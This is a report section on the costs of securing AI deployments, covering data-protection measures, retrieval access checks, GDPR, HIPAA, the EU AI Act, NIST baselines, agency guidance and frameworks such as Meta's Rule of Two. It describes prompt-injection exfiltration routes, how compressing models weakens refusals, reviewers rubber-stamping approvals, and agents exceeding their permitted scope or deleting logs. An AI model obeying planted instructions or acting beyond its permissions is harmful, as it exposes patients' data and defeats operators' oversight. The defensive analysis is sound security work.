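API customers benefit indirectly when a provider uses probes, but those probes enforce the provider's rules. Anthropic's weapons filter, for example, will not stop a shop's chatbot from offering a nonexistent discount. Customers need a separate filter to enforce their own rules. Uber found that models behind outside APIs couldn't reliably respond within 100 milliseconds. A customer with a similar time limit could host a small open model as the filter and still use an API for the main model.

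## What protecting sensitive data costs

An organisation that uses an outside model must share its text with at least one other company. Five measures limit what that company can see. In order from the one that hides the least to the one that hides the most, they are contractual limits, redaction, confidential computing, self-hosting and computing on encrypted data. The delay they add to summarising one patient record ranges from nothing to more than a day.

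### Contractual limits

A contract can forbid the provider from training models on a customer's data and require it to delete prompts and answers after a set period. Under the strictest terms, often called zero retention, the provider stores nothing once it has answered the request. These terms add no delay and need no extra computing.

Even with a contract, the provider's machines handle readable text, so the customer depends on the provider to keep its promises and to keep intruders out. Moia and colleagues mention a past flaw in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment addresses, which no contract could have prevented. A court can also order a provider to keep data that it would otherwise have deleted.

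Short retention limits the size of a loss. If a hospital sends 500 records a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, a thief who copies the provider's store gets 15,000 records, compared with 500 if the provider keeps them for one day. But the provider can't help reconstruct an incident once it has deleted the records, so the customer has to keep and protect its own logs.

### Redaction before sending

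*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a typical redactor, which runs three detectors on text before it leaves the organisation. The first looks for details the service already has, such as the name of the customer whose ticket it is handling. The second uses fixed patterns to find items such as phone numbers. The third is a small language-processing model that looks for names nobody supplied in advance. The redactor merges the results and replaces each item with a consistent placeholder, such as "PERSON_1", so the provider, logs and monitoring tools receive placeholders instead of the real values. The service can put the real values back into the answer.

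To hide personal details from a cloud operator, an organisation has to run the redactor on its own machines. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* recommends a cloud service that redacts personal details in a model's inputs and outputs. This protects the logs and the application's users, but the cloud operator still receives the original text.

Small miss rates add up over a long document. Suppose a patient record contains 40 identifying details, and a redactor finds 99% of such details, with each miss independent of the others. It will miss at least one detail in 33% of records (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>). If it finds only 95%, that share rises to 87%. Errors are probably not independent, since a redactor that misses an unusual surname once may miss it throughout the record. For the same overall miss rate, fewer records would then contain a miss, but those that did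 would contain more. The miss rate also depends on the kind of text, so a hospital would need to test a redactor on its own notes.

Even after every name and identifying number has been removed from a clinical record, a rare diagnosis, an occupation and the date of an accident may be enough to identify the patient. Removing those details too would take out much of the information a summary is meant to convey.

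Studies disagree about how much redaction harms answers. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered original and redacted versions of the same prompts, and a judge model chose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the original prompt for 78% of the 50 prompts with personal details and 80% of the 50 with secrets. A judge from another model family preferred the answer to the original in 75% of 20 cases. If redaction made no difference, the expected figure would be about 50%. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool and its developers' own tests, reports that most anonymised texts lost little of their usefulness.

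Both findings could be true. A judge that has to pick a winner may choose the slightly more specific answer nearly every time, so a high preference rate doesn't mean a large loss. Larger models may also handle placeholders better than a 4-billion-parameter model. The loss probably depends on whether the task needs the missing details. A summary can refer to "PERSON_1" without harm, but removing dates from a medical history can hide the order of events.

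### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs the model in a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. In a step called attestation, the customer's software checks a hardware-signed report of which software the enclave has loaded before sending any data. A customer that skips this check has only the provider's promise that the data is protected, as it would under a contract.

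Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing prevents the hardware's operator from reading either the prompts or the model's weights. A company could therefore offer a closed model in an enclave on someone else's hardware without revealing its weights.

Estimates of the slowdown range from under 1% to 39%. The table shows the share of output lost when researchers switched the protection on.

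| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor | Llama 2 7B, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 GPU | Llama 2 7B, various input and batch sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral 7B, overloaded server | 15% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, overloaded server | 17% |
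| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 GPU, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 64 simultaneous requests | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14% |

The first two rows come from Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and the next two from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a smaller penalty for larger batches and longer inputs on the newer H200, as Chrapek and colleagues did on the H100.

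Asad and Grunseid explain most of the variation. Encryption hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU. One common serving program sends about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, so encryption adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In the 39% case, a larger delay came from the GPU waiting after every step while the system copied the new token back through the encrypted channel. A modified program copies the token in the background, but this change was not yet standard in June 2026. With several GPUs, traffic between them also needs encrypting, and software can't remove the delay this adds.

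Confidential.ai employees wrote the paper, and the company presumably benefits from reporting small losses, but the paper also reports the large ones. An operator that loses 39% of its output needs 64% more hardware to serve the same traffic. Asking a provider which software it runs could therefore save more than changing the hardware.

Wang, Waqas and Smith report that turning protection on raised the average wait for the first words from Qwen3-30B-A3B by 28%, from 395 to 504 seconds. The waits were so long because the test sent five requests per second to a server that could complete about one. Users of a server with spare capacity would notice much less added delay. With 40 or 50 requests in progress at a time, the median response took only about 9% longer.

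However, the protected server reached its limit sooner. At 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first words was 2.9 seconds without protection and 20.8 seconds with it. The researchers advise reserving 15–25% more capacity at first and then measuring the limit for each model.

CPUs can be cheaper than GPUs for small jobs. Chrapek and colleagues found that running Llama 2 7B with 128 tokens in and out cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a confidential Intel CPU. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer inputs. CPUs are a poor fit for models that need two of them, because the slowdown on Intel's easier-to-use system then rose to 12–24%.

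Confidential computing still requires trust in the chip maker and in all the software inside the enclave. A program in the enclave that writes prompts to an outside log defeats the protection. The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted and doesn't protect direct links between GPUs, according to Chrapek and colleagues, while the newer Blackwell generation addresses both problems. These speed tests don't show whether the protection would withstand an attack. Asad and Grunseid assume it would, and Wang, Waqas and Smith switched off Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, for their test.

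### Self-hosting

An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines doesn't share the text with a model provider, but it has to handle hardware, updates, monitoring and defence against intruders itself. Insiders remain a threat, and a small organisation may protect its servers less well than a large provider would.

The cost per request depends mainly on volume, because most of the spending is fixed. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. Suppose the rest of the server costs $20,000, the machine lasts four years, and power and space cost $2,500 a year. Suppose also that maintenance takes 500 hours a year at the earlier rate of $59 an hour. The total is then $44,500 a year, two-thirds of it for staff time.

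| Summaries per day | Cost per summary |
|---|---|
| 500 | 24 cents |
| 5,000 | 2.4 cents |
| 50,000 | 0.24 cents |

If an outside provider charges 1 cent per summary, self-hosting becomes cheaper at about 12,000 summaries a day. An organisation that already runs similar servers might need only 100 hours of staff time, which lowers the threshold to about 5,700 a day. The last row assumes that one server can keep up. In Wang, Waqas and Smith's test, an H100 completed about one request per second with answers of roughly 1,000 tokens, which would be 86,000 requests a day if they arrived evenly. Real traffic has peaks, and a service that must not fail needs a second server. In Casoria and colleagues' simulations of security teams, self-hosting also rarely saved money at typical volumes.

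Self-hosting also limits the choice of model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months.

Being a few months behind the newest models may not matter for summaries, which older models already write well, but it matters more for difficult agent tasks. If a completed task is worth $20, each percentage-point drop in the success rate costs 20 cents per attempt, which could easily exceed the price of the model calls.

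These gaps apply to the best downloadable models, which may be too large for a small server. The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The H100 that Chrapek and colleagues rented has 94 gigabytes, so it can hold such a model only if the model is compressed. A trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits, which takes at least six B200s. An organisation with one GPU will therefore be more than three months behind.

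### What shrinking a model can break

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, describe how the usual ways of fitting a model onto smaller hardware can weaken its security:

- **Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. The rounding errors can combine with a carefully designed input and push the model past a refusal that the full version would have kept.
- **Pruning** deletes weights that contribute little to ordinary text. Weights that make the model refuse harmful requests may look unimportant by that measure, so the pruned model can remain fluent while becoming easier to jailbreak. It may also lose track of safety instructions given early in a long conversation.
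- **Splitting** a model across devices sends lists of internal numbers over the network. These look meaningless, but an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct the input from them.
- **Further training on local data** can make a model memorise private details and reveal them later.

Quantisation also makes hardware attacks more damaging. In a 4-bit model, changing one bit can alter a weight by half or reverse its sign. An attacker usually needs to run code on the same machine to do this, so the risk is lower on a dedicated server than on a shared one.

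Published safety scores for a full model don't necessarily apply to the compressed version, so an operator should repeat its jailbreak and prompt-injection tests on the exact model file it will run. For a summariser used only by hospital staff, weaker refusals matter less than weaker resistance to instructions hidden in a referral letter.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on an encrypted prompt without decrypting it. The user encrypts the prompt, keeps the only key, and decrypts the result that the server returns. Unlike confidential computing, this doesn't depend on trusting the server's hardware.

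The method is slow because the encryption scheme used for most language models supports only addition and multiplication. The server has to approximate every other function with long chains of these operations. It can do only a limited number of multiplications before it must run a slow step called bootstrapping, which makes further multiplications possible.

Reading a prompt is the faster part, because the server can process many tokens together. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds to process a 128-token input with Llama 3 8B on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported processing 128 private tokens with the same model in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

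Generating text is slower because each token depends on the one before. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per output token for Llama 3 8B on one A100 GPU with a context of 512 tokens, and 6.8 minutes with about 8,000. Asad and Grunseid measured 5.5 milliseconds per token for an unprotected model of the same size on a B200, a newer GPU. The protected model was more than 50,000 times slower, though the newer hardware accounts for part of that difference.

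Speed claims for private inference are hard to compare. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a GPU. *ROSETTA*, which shares several authors with *Cachemir*, reimplemented its method and measured 8.2 minutes. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs.

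The review also covers secure multi-party computation, which divides the data between machines so that none can read it alone. It can be faster than homomorphic encryption, but it sends huge amounts of data between the machines, and some versions fail if the machines' operators collude. The largest model in the review with conventional protection has 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024.

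Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between about two minutes and several hours per token with encryption, compared with tens of milliseconds without it. The two-minute figure leaves out preparation. Each query would also need about 1.4 terabytes of key material, which takes about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

Encryption hides the text but may reveal its length and how long it takes to process. Most designs also assume that the server follows the procedure correctly. A dishonest server might return a wrong summary of a patient's record even if it can't read the record.

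### Checking access before retrieval

The five measures protect data from the provider, but they don't stop an employee from using the model to see a colleague's files. A system that looks up documents for the model can enforce access rights before the model reads the documents, or it can try to remove forbidden material from the answer.

To check permissions before retrieval, the system stores a list of permitted users or groups with each document and searches only the documents the current user may open. The search has to run with that user's rights. If it runs under a service account that can read everything, the model becomes the confused deputy described earlier. AWS recommends passing the user's identity to the agent with standard login tokens and enforcing permissions outside the model.

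Some systems search everything and discard forbidden results before the model sees them. This is also safe if the check works, but it can leave the model too little information to answer the question. If a user is allowed to open 10% of the documents and the search returns the best 20, only two remain on average.

Filtering the answer is much weaker. The filter has to detect confidential facts after the model has paraphrased or combined them, and check whether this user may see them. By then the model provider has received the documents, and the logs may contain them too.

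Access checks take little computing, but somebody has to keep the permissions current. If a nurse changes wards and the index still has the old permissions, the system will show the nurse too many records or too few. A hospital also needs an emergency override that records each use, because wrongly blocking access can delay treatment.

An organisation can run the document store in an enclave as well. When Chrapek and colleagues put a complete retrieval system, including its database, inside an enclave on an Intel processor, it ran 6–7% slower.

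### The hospital summariser

Suppose the hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each about 300 tokens long, from records of about 8,000 tokens. An outside provider takes 5 seconds and charges 1 cent per summary. An A100 costs $2 an hour to rent. These figures are assumptions for illustration, and the others are calculated from them and the measurements above.

| Option | Time per summary | Cost per summary | Remaining exposure |
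|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | 5 s | 1 cent | The provider can read every record, as can anyone who breaks in |
| Redaction | Probably under 1 s more | 1 cent, plus a little computing | The provider sees the clinical details and any identifiers the redactor misses |
| Confidential computing | 5.5–5.7 s | About 1.1 cents | Flaws in the hardware or in the software inside the enclave |
| Self-hosting, 30B model on one H100 | About 6 s, plus reading time | 24 cents | The hospital's own staff, and intruders in its network |
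| Encrypted inference, 8B model on one A100 | 34 hours, plus reading time | At least $68 | Length and timing of each request |

The confidential-computing row uses two of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each with about 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Confidential computing reduced output by 12.6% with MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s and by 8.3% with Qwen3.5-397B on eight. Asad and Grunseid had switched off some optimisations, so a well-tuned service might do better.

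Encrypted inference is not feasible here. Even overnight preparation allows only about 12 hours, and 500 summaries a day would occupy about 700 A100s. It would also require a much weaker model than the other options can use.

Self-hosting costs about $43,000 a year more than a contract alone. At $10.22 million per breach, the US average that Casoria and colleagues used, self-hosting pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of a breach by about 0.4 percentage points. It could also raise that probability if the hospital's servers are easier to break into than the provider's.

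At these prices, confidential computing removes most of the provider's access for about $200 a year. It is therefore the better choice if a provider offers a suitable model this way and the hospital can verify the attestation. Otherwise, the hospital could combine zero retention with redaction, if clinicians find the redacted summaries accurate enough. Health-privacy law may narrow the choice further. Under every option, the hospital needs to check each clinician's access rights before the system retrieves a record.

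## What laws, official guidance and frameworks require

A hospital that has found the cheapest adequate way to produce its summaries still has to check that the law allows it. Some legal rules let an organisation weigh the cost of a security control against the risk, much as the expected-loss rule does. Others require a particular control whatever it costs, and many laws contain both kinds of rule. Official guidance and company frameworks offer ready-made ways to sort deployments by risk, though they don't bind most organisations.

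### Rules that take cost into account

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing measures, organisations must consider "the state of the art, the costs of implementation", the kind of processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and regular testing as measures to use where appropriate.

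Article 32 concerns the risk to the people in the records, while a company calculating its expected loss would normally count only its own losses. If a psychiatric history leaks, the hospital may spend a few hundred dollars on letters and legal fees, and the patient may lose a job. A hospital that uses the expected-loss rule for compliance therefore has to include the patient's loss in L.

Cost also affects an organisation's choice of measure more than the level of security it needs. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, takes this view in its guidelines on the similarly worded Article 25. An organisation may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but a small budget doesn't excuse having none. The hospital would struggle to justify leaving out access checks before retrieval, because they are cheap and well established. The law is unlikely to require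 encrypted inference that costs $68 or more per summary.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires their security measures to be "appropriate and proportionate" given the state of the art, relevant standards and the cost of implementation. Proportionality also depends on an organisation's size and exposure to risk, and on the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society. Cost can influence how an organisation covers the ten areas listed in the article, but the organisation must cover them all. They include incident handling, backups, access control and the security of suppliers, which would include a model provider.

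In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic patient data at healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It names "the costs of security measures" as one of four factors in choosing them. The others are the organisation's size and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, and the probability and criticality of the risks.

HIPAA divides many of its detailed measures into required and addressable ones. An organisation must implement every required measure. It must also assess whether each addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting, and implement those that are. Otherwise, it must record its reasons and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Required measures include a unique login for each user and a procedure for emergency access to records. Encryption of stored data is addressable, so a small clinic could in principle document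 a different way to protect its prompt logs.

The US health department proposed in January 2025 to end this distinction and make all such measures mandatory. According to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026), the proposal would also expand encryption and multi-factor authentication requirements, and require a penetration test every 12 months and a vulnerability scan every six. Hospitals would need written confirmation each year that their contractors have certain technical safeguards.

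The department had planned to finish the revision in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that the department may be considering a narrower version. The existing rule, last changed in 2013, applies in the meantime. A hospital that signs a three-year contract with a model provider now could still ask for the annual confirmation, since the contract would run well past the projected date.

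### Rules that fix a control in advance

Other parts of the same laws apply regardless of cost. Under HIPAA, a hospital can't send patient data to an outside model without a business associate agreement, a contract in which the provider accepts duties to protect the data. The health department's guidance on cloud services applies this requirement even to a company that stores only encrypted data and has no key. So although confidential computing reduces what the provider can see, it is unlikely to remove the need for the contract.

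Redaction could in theory take the records outside HIPAA. The simplest route, safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and most locations smaller than a state. The redactor in the earlier example left at least one identifying detail in 33% of records. Those records would not qualify, so the hospital would still need the agreement.

GDPR requires an organisation to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, and it restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. The article may not apply to an agent that only recommends a decision, if a person really makes the decision.

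EU payment law goes further and specifies the control itself. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires banks and other payment companies to authenticate a customer with two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication produces a code that is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the customer.

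An agent can prepare such a payment, but the customer normally has to confirm it. The code would stop an attacker who changed the account number after the customer confirmed, but it would not protect against a false number on the original invoice unless the customer noticed it.

The regulation also allows a payment company to skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until these payments exceed €100 in total or five in number. The company may also skip it for larger low-risk payments if its measured fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the limit is €100 with a fraud rate of up to 0.13%, €250 with up to 0.06% and €500 with up to 0.01%. A company could use the same approach for its own agents, raising the value of the actions they may take alone only while measured losses stay below a set rate.

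### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Its main security duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, that already need approval under other EU laws.

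The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The article doesn't list cost as a factor, but it lets deployers organise their own staff and resources for oversight.

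Providers are mainly responsible for the technical security requirements in Article 15, which include resistance to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to fool the model. Deployers' security duties come from the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions require the system to run without internet access, a deployer that connects it to the internet breaks the law even if no harm follows.

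An organisation can formally comply with the oversight duty and gain little security. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers, who might well count as competent and trained, stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a list of events that trigger intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An operator could also plant test cases to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

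The logging duty also creates a security risk. At 500 summaries a day, six months of logs cover about 91,000 summaries. If the logs contain the full text, a thief could take six times as many records as from a provider that keeps data for 30 days. A deployer can reduce this risk by logging only which record the system opened, when, and for whom, and leaving the text in the records system, provided the deployer can still reconstruct an incident from the logs.

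None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply. Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

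The product-information chatbot isn't high-risk, and the coding agent probably isn't either, unless it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The hospital tool would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. That depends largely on its intended purpose, so a tool that suggests diagnoses would qualify, but one that shortens notes might not.

### How NIST ties controls to impact

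US federal agencies must use a NIST standard called FIPS 199 to rate the harm that could result if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The highest of the three ratings determines which baseline, or starting set of controls, the agency takes from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Other organisations can use the same method voluntarily.

| Category | Expected harm from a failure | Controls in the baseline, including enhancements |
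|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | About 150 |
| Moderate | Serious, such as significant injury that isn't life-threatening | About 290 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic, such as loss of life | About 370 |

Using the highest rating matters for the hospital. A leak of patient records might be rated moderate, but a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone. The integrity rating would then be high, and so would the rating for the whole system.

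Cost does not affect the rating. An organisation can consider cost afterwards, when it adapts the baseline to its circumstances, but it must justify any control it removes or replaces. The moderate and high baselines, but not the low one, include least privilege, which limits each user and program to the access it needs, and blocking network connections by default. Boundary-Bench's results give a rough idea of the burden such controls place on a coding agent.

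The baselines predate agents and don't cover all the risks agents pose. For example, none of the three includes the control for preventing data theft through a network boundary. An organisation could implement the whole moderate baseline and still let an agent upload files through an approved domain, as happened in the attack on Cowork.

NIST is writing overlays to fill such gaps. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system by adding controls, changing their wording or suggesting values for their settings. In an outline, NIST (2026) plans to list the known attacks on AI systems, match each to controls in the catalogue, and adapt those that the moderate baseline lacks or explains too generally. Its examples include the control against data theft.

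That outline covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The volume on generative AI comes later, and the one on single and multiple agents comes last. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. As of its 20 October update, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft later than the January outline. That update gave the project its present name, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

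The overlays will be voluntary for most organisations, and NIST invites them to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful. NIST wrote the overlays on the assumption that every AI system is moderate-impact, though it may change this. A hospital whose summariser is rated high-impact would have to add the remaining controls from the high-impact baseline itself.

### The six agencies' advice on agents

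Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents first, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

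People should approve actions where an error could cause serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, so that the agent can't exempt itself. A person should also approve any request to delete logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

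Two parts of the guidance are hard to reconcile. The introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but an agent with only such tasks would rarely need approval for a system reset. The conclusion is less strict and recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, then expanding step by step. This approach is more practical and matches the agencies' advice to increase an agent's independence gradually and reduce it after failures.

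The agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk before efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. This makes sense while p<sub>0</sub> is hard to estimate, because an operator can still reduce L, for example by keeping backups and having an agent archive files instead of deleting them.

The agencies recommend fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, a central authorisation check on each request and a second agent to validate new tasks. These measures add delay and expense, but the agencies give no figures for either. Requiring human approval for every outgoing connection would be a particular problem for a coding agent that downloads many packages, because the frequent prompts would probably cause the approval fatigue described earlier. A list of approved domains, with human approval only for exceptions,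 would be more workable.

Agents are already used for more than low-risk tasks. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Fisher (2026) writes in *Back to the Future*, a NIST article on identity for agents, that businesses are deploying them rapidly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes agents in increasingly complex roles across business systems, though OpenAI has an interest in their adoption.

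Because sensitive agents are widely used, many operators need advice on running them as well as on avoiding them. Most of the guidance is about running them, including separate identities for agents, short-lived credentials, isolation and tested ways to roll back changes. Wide use doesn't show that the agencies are too cautious, since many organisations may be accepting risks they haven't measured.

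### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems by how much they can change and who starts them. The three versions of the meeting agent described earlier are its first three scopes:

1. **No agency:** the system can read and recommend but changes nothing.
2. **Prescribed agency:** it can make changes, but a person must approve each one.
3. **Supervised agency:** a person starts the task, and the agent then acts within set limits without further approval.
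4. **Full agency:** the agent starts tasks itself. For example, it reads in meeting notes that the participants want to meet again, finds a free time and sends the invitation.

For each scope, AWS considers six dimensions of security.

| Dimension | Lower scopes | Higher scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User logins and read-only accounts | Short-lived credentials and continuous checks on whom the agent acts for |
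| Memory and data | Validation and encryption of stored information | Stronger protection against planted memories, and automatic classification of data |
| Logging | Records of each step and of policy enforcement | Records of the agent's reasoning, analysis of its behaviour and regular human audits |
| Controls on the agent | Checks on inputs and outputs | Sandboxes, resource limits, anomaly detection and automatic containment |
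| Boundaries | Fixed limits | Limits that can adapt to the context |
| Coordination | A set sequence of steps | Management of several agents and tools, with ways to undo changes |

An organisation that wants to give an agent more autonomy can use the matrix as a checklist of what to strengthen before the agent moves up a scope. The adaptive limits need caution because they fit poorly with AWS's own advice to put deterministic controls first. An attacker who can influence the context may be able to loosen a limit that depends on it. For the worst possible actions, a fixed limit is safer in every scope.

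### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses one threat, prompt injection, and assumes that no filter can detect it reliably. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

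An attacker who wants to steal emails needs all three properties, because the planted instruction has to reach the agent and the agent has to be able to read the emails and send them out. Removing any one property prevents the attack. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders (no A), work in a test environment without real data (no B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (no C). If a task needs all three properties, the agent requires human approval or another reliable check.

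An agent can change its combination of capabilities during a session, but only with care. Meta describes an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate externally before it connects to internal systems. Any instruction planted in a web page it read is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send private data out.

The rule is easier to apply than the matrix because each property has a yes-or-no answer, but "trusted" can be hard to define. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent with production access avoids property A by reading only text from approved authors. However, the malicious prompt in Anthropic's security exercise came from an employee, so such a filter would have let it through.

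Meta acknowledges that the rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes. An agent with only properties B and C can satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong database. In the AmPermBench tests, agents exceeded their permitted scope without any attacker.

### The three deployments compared

| Deployment | NIST category | Six agencies' advice | AWS scope | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
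| Product-information chatbot | Low | Acceptable | 1 | A only |
| Hospital summariser | Moderate or high | Too sensitive | 1 | A and B |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Moderate or high | Too risky | 2 to 4 | A, B and C |

The coding agent is in scope 2 if a person approves every change, scope 3 if a person only starts the task, and scope 4 if an alert from the live system can start it. Under Meta's rule, it can't run unsupervised. To comply, the operator could remove its production credentials, keep outside issue reports and code comments away from it, or require approval for its changes.

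AWS's matrix puts the chatbot and the summariser in the same scope because neither can change anything, but a leak from the summariser would be far worse. An operator who relied only on the scope would underprotect the hospital. NIST's categories separate the two clearly. The agencies' advice is hard to apply to the summariser, which is barely an agent because it only reads one record and writes one summary.

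The summariser satisfies the Rule of Two only while it has no way to send data out. If its display automatically loads images from web addresses, a planted instruction in a referral letter could make the model write an image address that contains patient details, and loading the image would send those details to the attacker. Meta's travel assistant guards against a similar weakness by visiting only addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed.

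Neither AWS nor Meta gives figures for latency, price or measured effect. Meta mentions friction for users and lost capabilities as trade-offs but doesn't estimate them. The operator therefore can't tell from the rule which of the coding agent's three options is least burdensome. If a run includes 20 changes to the live system, approving them all costs about $10 at the earlier estimate of 50 cents each, plus the time the agent spends waiting. How much excluding outside text would limit the agent depends on how often it needs that text to fix a fault, which only the operator can measure. The benefit of approval is just as uncertain, because a reviewer can satisfy the rule by approving every change without reading it.

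## Surveys of practice and reports of incidents

Surveys and usage logs give some idea of what operators do in practice, as opposed to what they should do under frameworks and laws. Incident reports describe what happened when a control was missing or faulty.

### A survey of agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Only 86 of the survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use, and the main findings are based on those. Because respondents could skip questions, the best-known result, that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, is based on 60 answers. Even if those 60 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

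The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people at events and a course on agents run by the University of California, Berkeley, and through social media and their own professional networks. They also set out to study successful deployments, so teams that abandoned an agent after an accident are probably underrepresented.

The 68% figure measures how long agents run, not how well people supervise them. An agent that makes eight tool calls and hands a draft to a clerk counts towards it, whether or not the clerk reads the draft. This difference matters because users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts.

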